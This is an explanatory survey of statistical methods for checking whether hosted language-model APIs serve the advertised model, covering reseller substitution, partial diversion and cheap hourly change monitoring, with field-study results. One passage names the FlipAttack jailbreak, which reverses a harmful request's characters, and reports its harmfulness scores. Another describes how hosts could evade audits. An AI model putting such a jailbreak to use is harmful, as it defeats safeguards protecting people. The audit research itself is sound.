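In 2024 Gao and colleagues tested companies that host Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run a reference copy themselves. They sent the same prompts to the copy and to each endpoint, and measured how far apart the two sets of answers were. Their measure builds on the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers *y* and *y*′ of up to *L* tokens have the same token:

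$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, then compares agreement within each sample with agreement between the samples. If *p* and *p*′ are two reference answers to a prompt, and *q* and *q*′ are two answers from the endpoint,

$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb{E}[k(p,p')]+\mathbb{E}[k(q,q')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)]$$

When the two systems behave alike, mixed pairs agree as often as the others and the result is close to zero.

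Suppose a tester asks the reference and the endpoint three times each what a tomato is, and counts each word as a token. The reference gives "a fruit", "a fruit" and "a berry". The endpoint gives "a berry", "a vegetable" and "a vegetable". The three pairs of reference answers agree in 2, 1 and 1 positions, an average of 4/3, and the endpoint's three pairs have the same average. The nine pairs of one reference answer and one endpoint answer agree in 10 positions in total, an average of 10/9. The MMD is therefore 4/3 + 4/3 − 20/9 = 4/9.

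A permutation test shows how often chance alone would produce a value as large as 4/9. There are 20 ways to split the six answers into two groups of three. Twelve of them give 4/9 and the other eight give less, so the p-value is 60 per cent. Three answers from each side are far too few to detect a difference reliably.

Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, each in one of five languages. They collected an average of 10 answers of up to 50 tokens per prompt from each of the two models being compared, at temperature 1. At a 5 per cent significance threshold, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. It was much weaker at telling 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones. When the researchers swapped one model for another, the test always detected the change, except between some members of the Llama family, where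 its power was about 75 per cent.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine companies, in the summer of 2024. An honest company might run Llama at either 32 or 16 bits, so an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from both references. Eleven of the 31 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test and Together AI's passed every test. (Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and says the company did not see the results before publication.)

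A failed test shows that an endpoint's answers differ from the reference model's, but not why. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it may still have used the right weights. Its sample answers mostly looked less varied than the reference's, which a lower temperature could cause.

### Resold access

Many customers buy access to closed models from middlemen. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", its term for services that resell models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, bypass the providers' regional restrictions and don't document where they send requests. It found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of which were published in peer-reviewed venues. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where OpenAI and some other providers don't sell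 access.

The researchers audited three of the services, with eight models at each, between September and December 2025. They used LLMmap, a program that sends an endpoint a fixed set of questions and finds the model in its database whose answers are most similar. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. Another three matched the advertised model, but their answers were unusually different from that model's.

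Some of these mismatches are more convincing than others. One service's DeepSeek-Reasoner matched DeepSeek-Chat, which answers without hidden reasoning, and its accuracy on competition mathematics, 39 points below the official model's, supports that match. The evidence is weaker for the four of the eleven endpoints that matched a larger or newer model from the same family. One sold as GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5, a swap that would cost the reseller money. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on the same mathematics. A model with nine billion parameters is very unlikely to score that high, so LLMmap probably misidentified both, though what they were running remains unknown.

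An endpoint can also pass an identity check but perform badly. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the LLMmap check, but each answered about 37 per cent of medical exam questions correctly, against 83.8 per cent for Google's own endpoint. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the services had switched off or cut back the model's hidden reasoning. The three scores were almost identical, so the services may also have shared a supplier.

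Resold access can also distort the results of safety research. One test used a jailbreak called FlipAttack, which reverses the characters of a harmful request. Answers from Google's own Gemini endpoint scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while those from the three resold versions scored 0.67 or 0.68. A researcher who bought access from one of these resellers would have reported that Gemini resists the attack better than it does.

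### Wrong answers as a fingerprint

Some moderately obscure questions can help identify a model because it always gives the same answer to them, often a wrong one. For example, a model might always put the surface of a small lake at 412 metres above sea level when the true figure is 380. A different model is unlikely to give the same wrong figure. An easy question, such as the capital of France, can't distinguish models because all models answer it correctly. If a question is too obscure, a model may give a different answer each time.

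*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), short for knowledge-boundary fingerprinting, turns this into a test for resold models. The tester asks the reference model to propose obscure numerical facts, then repeats each question with different wording and settings and keeps the questions that always get the same answer. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answers. In an experiment with four models, the reference later repeated its stored answers 84 to 93 per cent of the time, while the other models gave those answers 44 to 79 per cent of the time.

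Even the reference sometimes disagrees with its stored answers, so the tester measures how often this happens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 3 of 224 questions. To be cautious, KBF doesn't use the observed rate of 1.3 per cent but the 99 per cent upper confidence bound, *p*<sub>0</sub>, which works out at about 4.4 per cent. The tester then puts the *n* questions to the suspect endpoint and counts *k* disagreements. She reports a mismatch if

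$$\Pr(X\ge k)<0.05,\qquad X\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(n,p_0)$$

With 224 questions, that takes 16 disagreements, or about 7 per cent.

The researchers tested KBF on 16 commercial endpoints. They compared each one with every other model that was cheaper or in the same price class, since a reseller gains little by serving a more expensive one. KBF detected all 155 substitutions and raised no alarms in 16 controls that compared an endpoint with itself. Those 16 controls alone aren't strong evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because a method with a rate of 17 per cent would still pass them all about one time in twenty. With another 28 clean controls from September 2026, the corresponding rate falls to about 7 per cent. Once the tester has the questions, an audit costs about $0.67 even for GPT-6 Astra.

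On six resale platforms, KBF flagged 7 of 28 endpoints, two of them only narrowly. Six of the seven were sold as Claude models. Price seemed to matter where platforms offered the same Claude model at a low and a high price. KBF flagged the cheap version of Claude Opus 4.6 on five of seven platforms and the expensive version on one.

Fang and colleagues also ran LLMmap on 16 honest endpoints, and it misidentified five. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues had measured a false-alarm rate of only 3 per cent in their own controlled test. At that rate, fewer than one of the 24 shadow endpoints would have failed by mistake, but at 5 in 16, seven or eight would have. The shadow-API study is therefore good evidence that some resellers substitute models, but its figure of 45.8 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how many do.

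### When only some requests go to the substitute

A reseller can also send most requests to the right model and a few to a cheaper one. If it diverts a random share ε of requests, the probability that *n* requests include at least one diverted request is 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. With ε at 5 per cent and 60 requests, this is

$$1-0.95^{60}\approx 0.954$$

A tester who sends 60 requests will therefore almost certainly receive at least one answer from the substitute. This helps her only if she can recognise that answer, and a single answer is rarely enough to identify the model that produced it.

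Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, present a method called IRIS that takes this into account. It asks the endpoint for random numbers or strings. Language models are poor at randomness, and each has its own habits, such as favouring certain digits or avoiding repeats. The tester trains a classifier on random strings from the reference and from likely substitutes. If the classifier finds that a string is untypical of the reference, the string counts as a "tell". The reference itself produces tells at some low rate α, and the substitute produces them at a higher rate *q*. An endpoint that diverts a share ε of its requests produces them at the rate

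$$p=(1-\varepsilon)\,\alpha+\varepsilon q$$

If α is 2 per cent, *q* is 50 per cent and ε is 5 per cent, then *p* is 4.4 per cent. In 60 requests, the tester should expect 1.2 tells from an honest endpoint and 2.6 from the diverting one. To keep false alarms below 5 per cent, she can flag an endpoint only if it produces at least four tells, which the diverting endpoint does only 27 per cent of the time. She would need about 600 requests to detect it 95 per cent of the time.

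IRIS does this calculation before the tester contacts the suspect endpoint, and fixes the number of requests in advance. This tells her what the audit will cost, and whether it is feasible at all. It also prevents her from carrying on until she gets the result she expected. Afterwards she can estimate the diverted share from the fraction of tells, *f*:

$$\hat\varepsilon=\frac{f-\alpha}{q-\alpha}$$

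With 4.4 per cent tells, this gives 0.024/0.48, which is the correct 5 per cent. If she doesn't know which model the substitute is, she doesn't know *q*, but she can set it to 1, its highest possible value, to get a lower bound of about 2.4 per cent.

In tests on commercial models, IRIS detected a 30 per cent diversion 85 per cent of the time, with false alarms in 1.7 per cent of cases. These figures cover only pairs of models that a pilot run had shown to be distinguishable. In simulations, KBF detected diversions 95 per cent of the time once they reached 15 to 34 per cent with budget substitutes, or 22 to 55 per cent with substitutes of the same class.

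MMD tests can also fail to detect a substituted model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a Llama model with answers from its 8-bit version. When the 8-bit version supplied 20 per cent of the answers, the test did no better than chance.

The same study examines how a dishonest company could evade other tests that rely only on a model's text output. A company can detect questions from well-known benchmarks and send only those to the real model. It can also instruct a substitute model to give a false name, so a model's answer about its identity is weak evidence. In the study, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models generally identified themselves as Llama when the system prompt said they were.

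Quantization is hard to detect from a model's text, even when nobody tries to hide it. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from that of their 8-bit versions, with about 50 per cent accuracy, no better than chance. A similar classifier had distinguished entirely different models with about 98 per cent accuracy. Benchmark scores didn't help much either. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent and its 8-bit version scored 77.8. The researchers conclude that no test based on outputs is reliable against a company determined to cheat.

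KBF is harder to evade because its questions resemble ordinary ones, which makes them harder to spot than a request for a random string of digits. The tester can also generate new questions in private.

### Honest hosts that fail the test

The main objection to all these methods is that they may lead testers to accuse honest companies. A company can serve the right model and still produce outputs that differ from the tester's reference, because it uses a different numerical precision, adds a system prompt, penalises repetition or excludes unlikely tokens.

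Tests often detect differences between endpoints that serve the same model. IRIS found one in 14 of the 15 pairs of companies that Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared. Fang and colleagues compared honest endpoints with their references under six combinations of system prompt, temperature and added documents. In those comparisons, the test by Gao and colleagues raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials, while KBF raised none. Collecting more answers makes false alarms more likely, because the differences are real and a larger sample is more likely to reveal them.

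A customer might want to know about some of these differences. A host that promised 16-bit weights breaks that promise by serving 4-bit weights, even if the model's name is correct. Statistical tests can't determine which differences are acceptable, so the tester has to decide that before she starts.

One solution is to list the acceptable configurations and accuse the company only if none of them explains its answers. Statisticians call this a composite null hypothesis. Gao and colleagues used a small one, accepting both 32-bit and 16-bit weights. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, extends the list to 16 to 19 configurations, covering various temperatures, repetition penalties, limits on unlikely tokens and precisions, as well as a default system prompt.

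The method relies on a difference between honest variation and partial substitution. A higher temperature or a new system prompt makes all the answers somewhat more surprising to the reference model. A substitute that handles one request in ten makes only some answers surprising, but those may stand out a lot. The tester runs the named model on her own machine and uses it to score each answer from the endpoint. The surprisal *s<sub>t</sub>* of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. If the model expects an average surprisal of *H<sub>t</sub>* at that position, with variance σ<sub>*t*</sub><sup>2</sup>, the answer's score at temperature *T* is

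$$z(T)=\frac{\sum_t\left(s_t(T)-H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

Suppose an answer's expected total surprisal under the model is 24, with a standard deviation of 4, and the actual total is 38. Its score is (38 − 24)/4, or 3.5. The tester picks the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to about zero, which removes most of any shift that affects all answers. She then counts the answers that still score above 3.

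To set the threshold, she runs the same procedure on answers she generates herself under each acceptable configuration. For each configuration, she finds the count that only 5 per cent of its batches exceed, and she uses the highest of these counts. The most unusual acceptable configuration therefore sets the threshold for every endpoint, and adding another to the list can raise the threshold but not lower it. A list that is too short can cause the method to flag legitimate endpoints. If the list had left out the repetition penalties, the method would have flagged the model developer's own endpoint.

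The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent on 26 endpoints that served the model they named, either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. The table shows how often *API-TAIL* detected selected substitutes with 200 requests.

| Named model and substitute | Longest answer | 5% diverted | 10% diverted | 25% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by the previous release | 30 tokens | 9% | 33% | 73% |
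| The same | 400 tokens | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| The same, with the substitute served by its developer | 400 tokens | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 30 tokens | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, replaced by a cheaper sibling | 30 tokens | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| The same | 400 tokens | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The method is good at detecting a model from another family, even at 5 per cent, but often poor at detecting the previous release of the same model. The third row shows that detection also depends on how the substitute is served, since the same old release was fairly easy to detect from one company and almost undetectable from another.

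Older tests lost far more power when the researchers calibrated them on the same list. Neither the MMD test nor a rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues detected a 10 per cent diversion in any of the simulated audits. In a separate check with its usual sampling settings, the MMD test also failed to detect a 25 per cent diversion.

Coding agents, programs such as Claude Code that edit and run software for a developer, vary even more. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) listed nine acceptable configurations of Qwen3.5-27B, with hidden reasoning on or off, different system prompts and 8-bit weights. They ran six existing methods on honest services, and each method wrongly flagged at least one. The MMD test, the rank test and IRIS always flagged a service that had switched reasoning off. KBF, which had raised no false alarms in its designers' trials, flagged an honest service in 67.5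 per cent of audits when the service used the model's standard settings for reasoning.

Lu and colleagues first tried tolerating larger differences. This failed because the honest configurations differed more from the default than some of the substitutes did. The test caught only 26 per cent of the substituted services when the tolerance was wide enough to pass every honest configuration. It never caught the three hardest substitutes: a 4-bit version, a version with its refusals removed and one with a small edit to its weights.

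Their method, CertClaim, compares the service with each acceptable configuration separately, using several kinds of evidence. It rejects the service only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. For example, an agent's choice of tools might fit only the configuration with reasoning on, while its factual errors fit only the one with reasoning off. No single configuration explains both findings, so CertClaim rejects the service. With one reference configuration, the researchers' own evidence led to false accusations in 68.6 per cent of audits of honest Qwen services. With all nine configurations, the rate was 1.4 per cent.

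Here too, each test could detect less with the longer list. The researchers recalibrated five existing methods on the full list and measured the probability that a substituted service would look more suspicious than an honest one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The MMD test scored 1.00 on five closed models, even against the hardest substitute for each, but only 0.37 on Qwen3.5-27B. Each of the five methods failed on at least one model. CertClaim averaged above 0.99 by combining evidence, which requires running batches of coding tasks under every configuration on the list.

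That figure comes from the researchers' own tests, and KBF's record is a reason to wait for independent ones. CertClaim also assumes that an honest company keeps to one configuration throughout an audit, but a company could spread requests over several variants without cheating. Someone also has to write the list, and honest companies will fail the test if the list is too short, while a dishonest one can pass if it is too generous.

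### Why closed models are harder

For closed models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, the only reference is the provider's own endpoint. This rules out API-TAIL and the rank test, which need the model's probabilities for every token. The MMD test, KBF, IRIS and CertClaim need only sample answers, so they can still test resellers, but not the provider itself. If OpenAI served a cheaper model under the name GPT-5, the reference would change too, and a reseller that passed on every request to OpenAI would still match it.

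Even for testing resellers, the provider's endpoint is an imperfect reference. The provider may update the model after the tester has collected her reference sample, and an honest reseller will then appear to have changed models. Sampling the provider and the reseller at the same time reduces this risk. The tester also can't try every acceptable configuration, as she could with open weights. She can change the settings the API offers, but not the provider's hidden prompts or numerical precision.

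A tester can check the provider itself by comparing its endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this with simple features of the text, such as word choice and sentiment. This method can only show that the endpoint's answers have changed.

Stronger evidence requires the provider's cooperation. One option is hardware attestation, in which the model runs in a sealed part of the chip called a trusted execution environment. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced throughput by less than 3 per cent for a small Llama model on one graphics card with 64 simultaneous requests. With this method, the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

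*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that requires less of the provider. Before launch, an auditor gets access to the model and trains a small add-on that makes the model's reasoning summaries favour a secret set of words. After that, the auditor needs only the published summaries, and counts how often those words appear. The count is evidence only about the summary, so a provider could still have the named model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer.

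## Hourly change detection at low cost

Detecting a five-point drop in accuracy can take about a thousand questions per version, so few outsiders can afford to run such a test every day. According to Chauvin and colleagues, DailyBench ran a benchmark on five models four times a day but ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Their alternative costs 14 cents a year per endpoint, but it shows only whether anything has changed and doesn't measure quality.

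### Logprob tracking

The method, logprob tracking, works on APIs that return logprobs. At intervals, the monitor sends the letter "x", requests one token of output and records the logprobs of the most likely tokens. This prompt is unrelated to any behaviour the tester cares about, but it works because most changes to a model, such as fine-tuning or quantization, alter all of its weights, which usually shifts the probabilities slightly on every prompt.

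Batching and rounding make the logprobs fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the monitor compares averages. For each token *i*, it averages the logprob over the requests in an earlier period, which gives *a<sub>i</sub>*, and over those in a later period, which gives *b<sub>i</sub>*. If *m* different tokens appeared, the test statistic is the mean absolute difference:

$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|a_i-b_i\right|$$

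The API returns only the top few tokens, so a token may be missing from some responses. When it is, the monitor fills in the lowest logprob from that response, because the missing token's logprob can't be higher.

Suppose an API returns three tokens, and the monitor makes three requests in each period:

| Token | Logprobs before | Average | Logprobs after | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
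| Hello | −0.49, −0.50, −0.51 | −0.50 | −0.59, −0.60, −0.61 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| It | −1.19, −1.20, −1.21 | −1.20 | −1.04, −1.05, −1.06 | −1.05 | 0.15 |
| X | −2.38, −2.40, −2.42 | −2.40 | −2.39, −2.40, −2.41 | −2.40 | 0.00 |

*S* is 0.25/3, or about 0.083. The tester runs a permutation test on the six responses to check whether chance could explain this value. There are 20 ways to split the responses into two groups of three, and only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped give a value this large. The p-value is therefore 10 per cent, the lowest possible with three requests per period. With ten requests per period there are 184,756 possible splits, and if again only those two gave a value as large as the observed one, the p-value would be about 0.001 per cent.

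In this example the probability of "Hello" falls from 61 to 55 per cent. A tester who could see only text would need more than 1,100 answers from each period to detect that fall reliably.

### How small a change it can detect

To compare monitoring methods, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 altered versions of an open-weight model. They fine-tuned some versions on 1 to 512 real user conversations with GPT-4, with one training step per conversation. They added random noise to the weights of others and deleted weights from the rest. Doing this to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters produced 290 altered versions. They mixed the one-token requests with unrelated traffic to reproduce the fluctuations of a busy server.

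They scored each method by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that comparing the original model with an altered version produces a larger test statistic than comparing the original with itself. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The competing methods were a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and the MMD test that Gao and colleagues had used on Llama endpoints.

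| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| MMD test | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap widely, so five models are too few to show that logprob tracking is more accurate overall than the algebra questions. Its advantage is clearer on small changes. When the researchers deleted weights, logprob tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 with one in 1,024 deleted, compared with one in 16 for the algebra questions and half for the MMD test. Logprob tracking could also detect a single step of fine-tuning. The choice of prompt hardly mattered, since a 33-token prompt improved the AUC by only about 0.01 over the letter "x".

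All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a cheaper kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each LoRA step changes a model much less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning does. In the smallest model, 256 LoRA steps changed the weights about as much as one ordinary step.

The $0.14 covers one request an hour for a year, at the prices the researchers assumed for GPT-4.1. A single response is not enough to show that a model has changed, and each test in the benchmark compared ten responses with ten others. A monitor on this budget therefore needs about ten hours after a change to gather a full new sample. Sending ten requests every hour would cost about $1.40 a year. The comparison with the other methods is still fair, because their prices also assume that each test pools ten hourly rounds of questions.

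### Monitoring 189 endpoints

The low cost let Chauvin and colleagues monitor 189 endpoints from ten companies for more than four months in 2025. They didn't know when real changes had happened, so they couldn't measure a false-alarm rate and chose a strict rule instead. Every hour, they compared the latest 24 responses with the previous 24. Each window covers a full day, so the daily rise and fall in traffic should largely cancel out. They reported a change only if *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. The second condition prevents repeated alarms from an endpoint that always fluctuates.

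An *S* of 1.0 means token probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The change in the worked example was 12 times smaller, so the rule would not have counted it. The field study therefore counts only large shifts and provides little evidence about changes as subtle as those in TinyChange.

It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Endpoint-years in the table are the total time for which the researchers watched a company's endpoints.

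| Company | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
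| All | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because the weights are public and fixed. Part of that share reflects the sample, since most of the endpoints served open-weight models. Even so, endpoints for open-weight models seem to have changed about four times as often as those for closed models. This estimate assumes that OpenAI, xAI and Azure served only closed models in this sample, which would put closed models at about a quarter of the monitoring time. Equal rates would then have produced about ten changes in closed models, but the study found three.

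OpenAI's record is also better than chance would explain. Its 19 endpoints showed no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, whereas the average rate would have produced about six. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year, and smaller changes would not have met the threshold. One of the detected changes affected GPT-4o on Azure, while OpenAI's own endpoint for the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o showed none from June to December.

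Some of the 37 changes were probably trivial. On one Chutes endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, which suggests a cosmetic change to the tokenizer. Two other changes appeared on both the free and paid versions of a model, so the study counted them twice.

In June and July 2025 the researchers asked four of the companies about changes they had suspected earlier. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No company confirmed a specific change, so the evidence for these changes remains statistical.

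### Prompts with two tied answers

Most endpoints don't return logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for these endpoints, B3IT (black-box border input tracking), which needs only the text of the first token. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are practically tied as the most likely to begin the answer.

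Near-ties are useful because a low temperature magnifies small differences in score. If only two tokens are possible and one leads by *g*, its probability at temperature *T* is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*g*/*T*</sup>). Suppose a small update raises that token's score by 0.01:

| Before the update | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.01 | *T* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two tokens are tied | 50% → 50.2% | 50% → 73% | 50% → 99.995% |
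| One token already leads by 1 | 73.1% → 73.3% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

At a temperature of 1, the update is barely detectable on either prompt. Near zero, the tied prompt switches from a mixture of two answers to a single answer, while the other prompt shows no change.

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. They measure how easy a small change is to detect by a signal-to-noise ratio, in which the signal is the shift in probabilities and the noise comes from random sampling. With two possible tokens it reduces to

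$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=\frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{T^2}$$

where *p* is the probability of the first token and *d* is how strongly the update moves the gap between the two scores. On a tied prompt, *p*(1 − *p*) stays at ¼, so the ratio grows without limit as *T* approaches zero. If one token leads, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks exponentially, much faster than *T*<sup>2</sup>, and the ratio falls to zero. The result holds whatever the model's weights are, so a tester can use it without seeing them.

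The researchers found many apparent ties between scores, although in theory two scores should almost never be exactly equal. They attribute the ties to the same rounding and batching effects that give identical requests different answers. An endpoint that always gave the same answer to the same request at temperature zero would have no border inputs to find.

To find border inputs, the tester sends thousands of one-token prompts, three times each, at temperature zero, and keeps those that don't always get the same first token. Three attempts miss a quarter of the evenly tied prompts, because three fair coin tosses all match that often, but a fourth attempt would use more requests on ordinary prompts than it saved. In the laboratory, 0.5 to 6 per cent of prompts were border inputs, depending on the model. At a rate of 1 per cent, finding one border input takes about 400 requests.

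The researchers looked for border inputs on 131 inexpensive endpoints and found at least one on 73 per cent of them, using 1,000 prompts per endpoint. With 2,000 prompts and some extra tokens for models that reason before answering, the figure rose to 78 per cent. The results can depend on the company serving the model as well as on the model itself. An earlier search found dozens of border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own API, but none in nearly 15,000 requests to the same model on Amazon's service.

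A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for another. The tester therefore has to search separately for each model, and may have to search again after a model changes because the old ties may have disappeared.

### From three samples to a decision

After the search, the tester samples each border input 50 times and records which tokens appear and how often. To check for a change later, she samples the input again. Under the simplest rule, she reports a change if any token appears in one set of samples but not the other.

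This rule needs many samples to be safe. Suppose two tokens are exactly tied, nothing has changed, and the tester takes three new samples. The probability that all three are the same token is

$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^3=25\%$$

The other token is then missing from the new set, so the rule raises a false alarm. With ten new samples, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.2 per cent, but the check costs more than three times as much. Using more prompts makes the simple rule more prone to false alarms, because any one prompt can trigger it. With five tied prompts and three samples each, it would raise a false alarm 76 per cent of the time.

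Chauvin and colleagues therefore compute the total variation distance for each prompt and average the results. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's old and new shares. If two tokens each had a 50 per cent share and all three new samples return the same token, the distance is 0.5. If the samples split two to one, it is about 0.17. On an unchanged endpoint with five such prompts, the average reaches 0.5 only if all three samples agree on every prompt, which happens about once in a thousand checks.

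The field study described below used a threshold of 0.5, which by my arithmetic makes it less sensitive than the theory suggests. If an update only breaks each tie in favour of one of the two old tokens, the average distance is close to 0.5 and could fall on either side of the threshold. Updates that introduce new first tokens are easy to detect because they produce a distance of up to 1.

In the laboratory the researchers avoided this problem by using the AUC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold. They tested nine models on a wider range of TinyChange alterations. B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year, and 0.87 on models with a single step of fine-tuning. A temperature-zero version of the MMD test reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

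The $2.20 pays for a complete check every hour, using 15 new requests. Logprob tracking with ten new requests an hour would cost about $1.40, so the price difference between the methods is much smaller than $0.14 against $2.20.

### Eight changes in 23 days

The researchers then monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days in early 2026, checking once a day to save money. They reported a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. This rule filters out brief faults, but they couldn't report a change until four days after it happened, and they would miss any problem the company fixed within three days.

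Eight endpoints changed, a rate of 2.4 changes per endpoint-year. This is nearly three times the rate in the logprob study, but eight events in so short a period are consistent with a rate of about one to five changes per endpoint-year. The two studies also used different endpoints and different rules.

A public record confirms one of the eight. On 29 January, Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model with twice as many parameters. Two others involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, and the researchers suggest that the other two companies may have made a similar swap. That is plausible, but neither company has confirmed it.

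Together AI disclosed the Mistral redirect with a name and a date, so it was not a silent update as Abraham and Bucknall define it. According to Together AI's *Deprecations*, the company redirects a model after three days' notice when the replacement is "materially the same model lineage", and does not redirect automatically when style or verbosity differs materially. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* calls the new Mistral model entirely different. A customer who missed the notice would have kept requesting the old name and received answers from the new model, but a cheap monitor would have detected the change.

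### What an alarm leaves open

Neither method identifies the cause of a change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a heavier monitor with the same limitation. It sends 800 short requests per check, converts the answers to embeddings and measures the distance between old and new ones. In December 2025 it detected a change in the responses of a model hosted by Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed, but did not report any change to the model.

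Some endpoints are so unstable that a single alarm means little. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues detected a change in nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint for Kimi K2, but none at the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer. A tester needs to know how an endpoint usually behaves before interpreting an alarm.

An alarm also doesn't show whether the model got better or worse. The size of *S* is a poor guide because it measures how far the probabilities moved on the letter "x". A new tokenizer could produce a large *S* without affecting any user, and a slight change in the weights could raise the error rate on medical questions while producing a small *S*.

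Some changes don't affect the first token. For example, a company could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop. Chauvin and colleagues consider such changes rare. Changes outside the model are probably a bigger gap in what the monitor can detect. If a company tightens the classifier that screens requests about weapons, a monitor that sends "x" would probably miss the change.

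B3IT also needs a temperature near zero and access to the first token, and newer closed models often allow neither. Some GPT-5 and Claude models reject or ignore the temperature setting, and at a temperature of 1 a tied prompt is hardly more sensitive than any other. Hidden reasoning also prevents monitoring, because the first token the model generates is part of the reasoning and the tester can't see it. For this reason, B3IT could not monitor OpenAI's gpt-oss models on Amazon's service. Even where temperature zero works, many endpoints behave differently there than at temperatures just above it. Chauvin suspects that endpoints handle zero as a special case but can't fully explain the difference, so samples taken at zero can't be safely compared with samples taken just above it.

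A request that consists of "x", asks for one token and arrives every hour is easy to recognise, so a dishonest company could keep the old model running for such requests or replay stored responses. Chauvin and colleagues reply that storing responses to every possible prompt would take too much memory, and that cheating on a few would create inconsistencies a tester could find, which would damage the company's reputation more than an undisclosed update. The argument is reasonable for companies that care about their reputation, but weaker for an anonymous reseller. Testers can make their probes harder to recognise by varying the prompts and timing and, where the terms allow it, by using several accounts.

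### From an alarm to a behavioural test

Chauvin and colleagues intend logprob tracking as a trigger for more thorough tests. Before running those tests, the tester should confirm the alarm. She can check that her own requests haven't changed, take a larger sample to see whether the shift persists, and look for an announcement. She can also compare results from other companies that serve the same model. If only one company's results shifted, the likely cause is a change at that company.

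The next step is to send the endpoint a fixed set of questions and compare the answers with a baseline collected before the alarm. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) recommend grouping these questions by the application's risks. In exploratory tests across several model versions, they found that targeted questions can reveal deterioration that does not show up in an overall score. A company that uses a model to write code might separately test whether the code runs, whether it arrives in the expected format and whether the model refuses legitimate requests.

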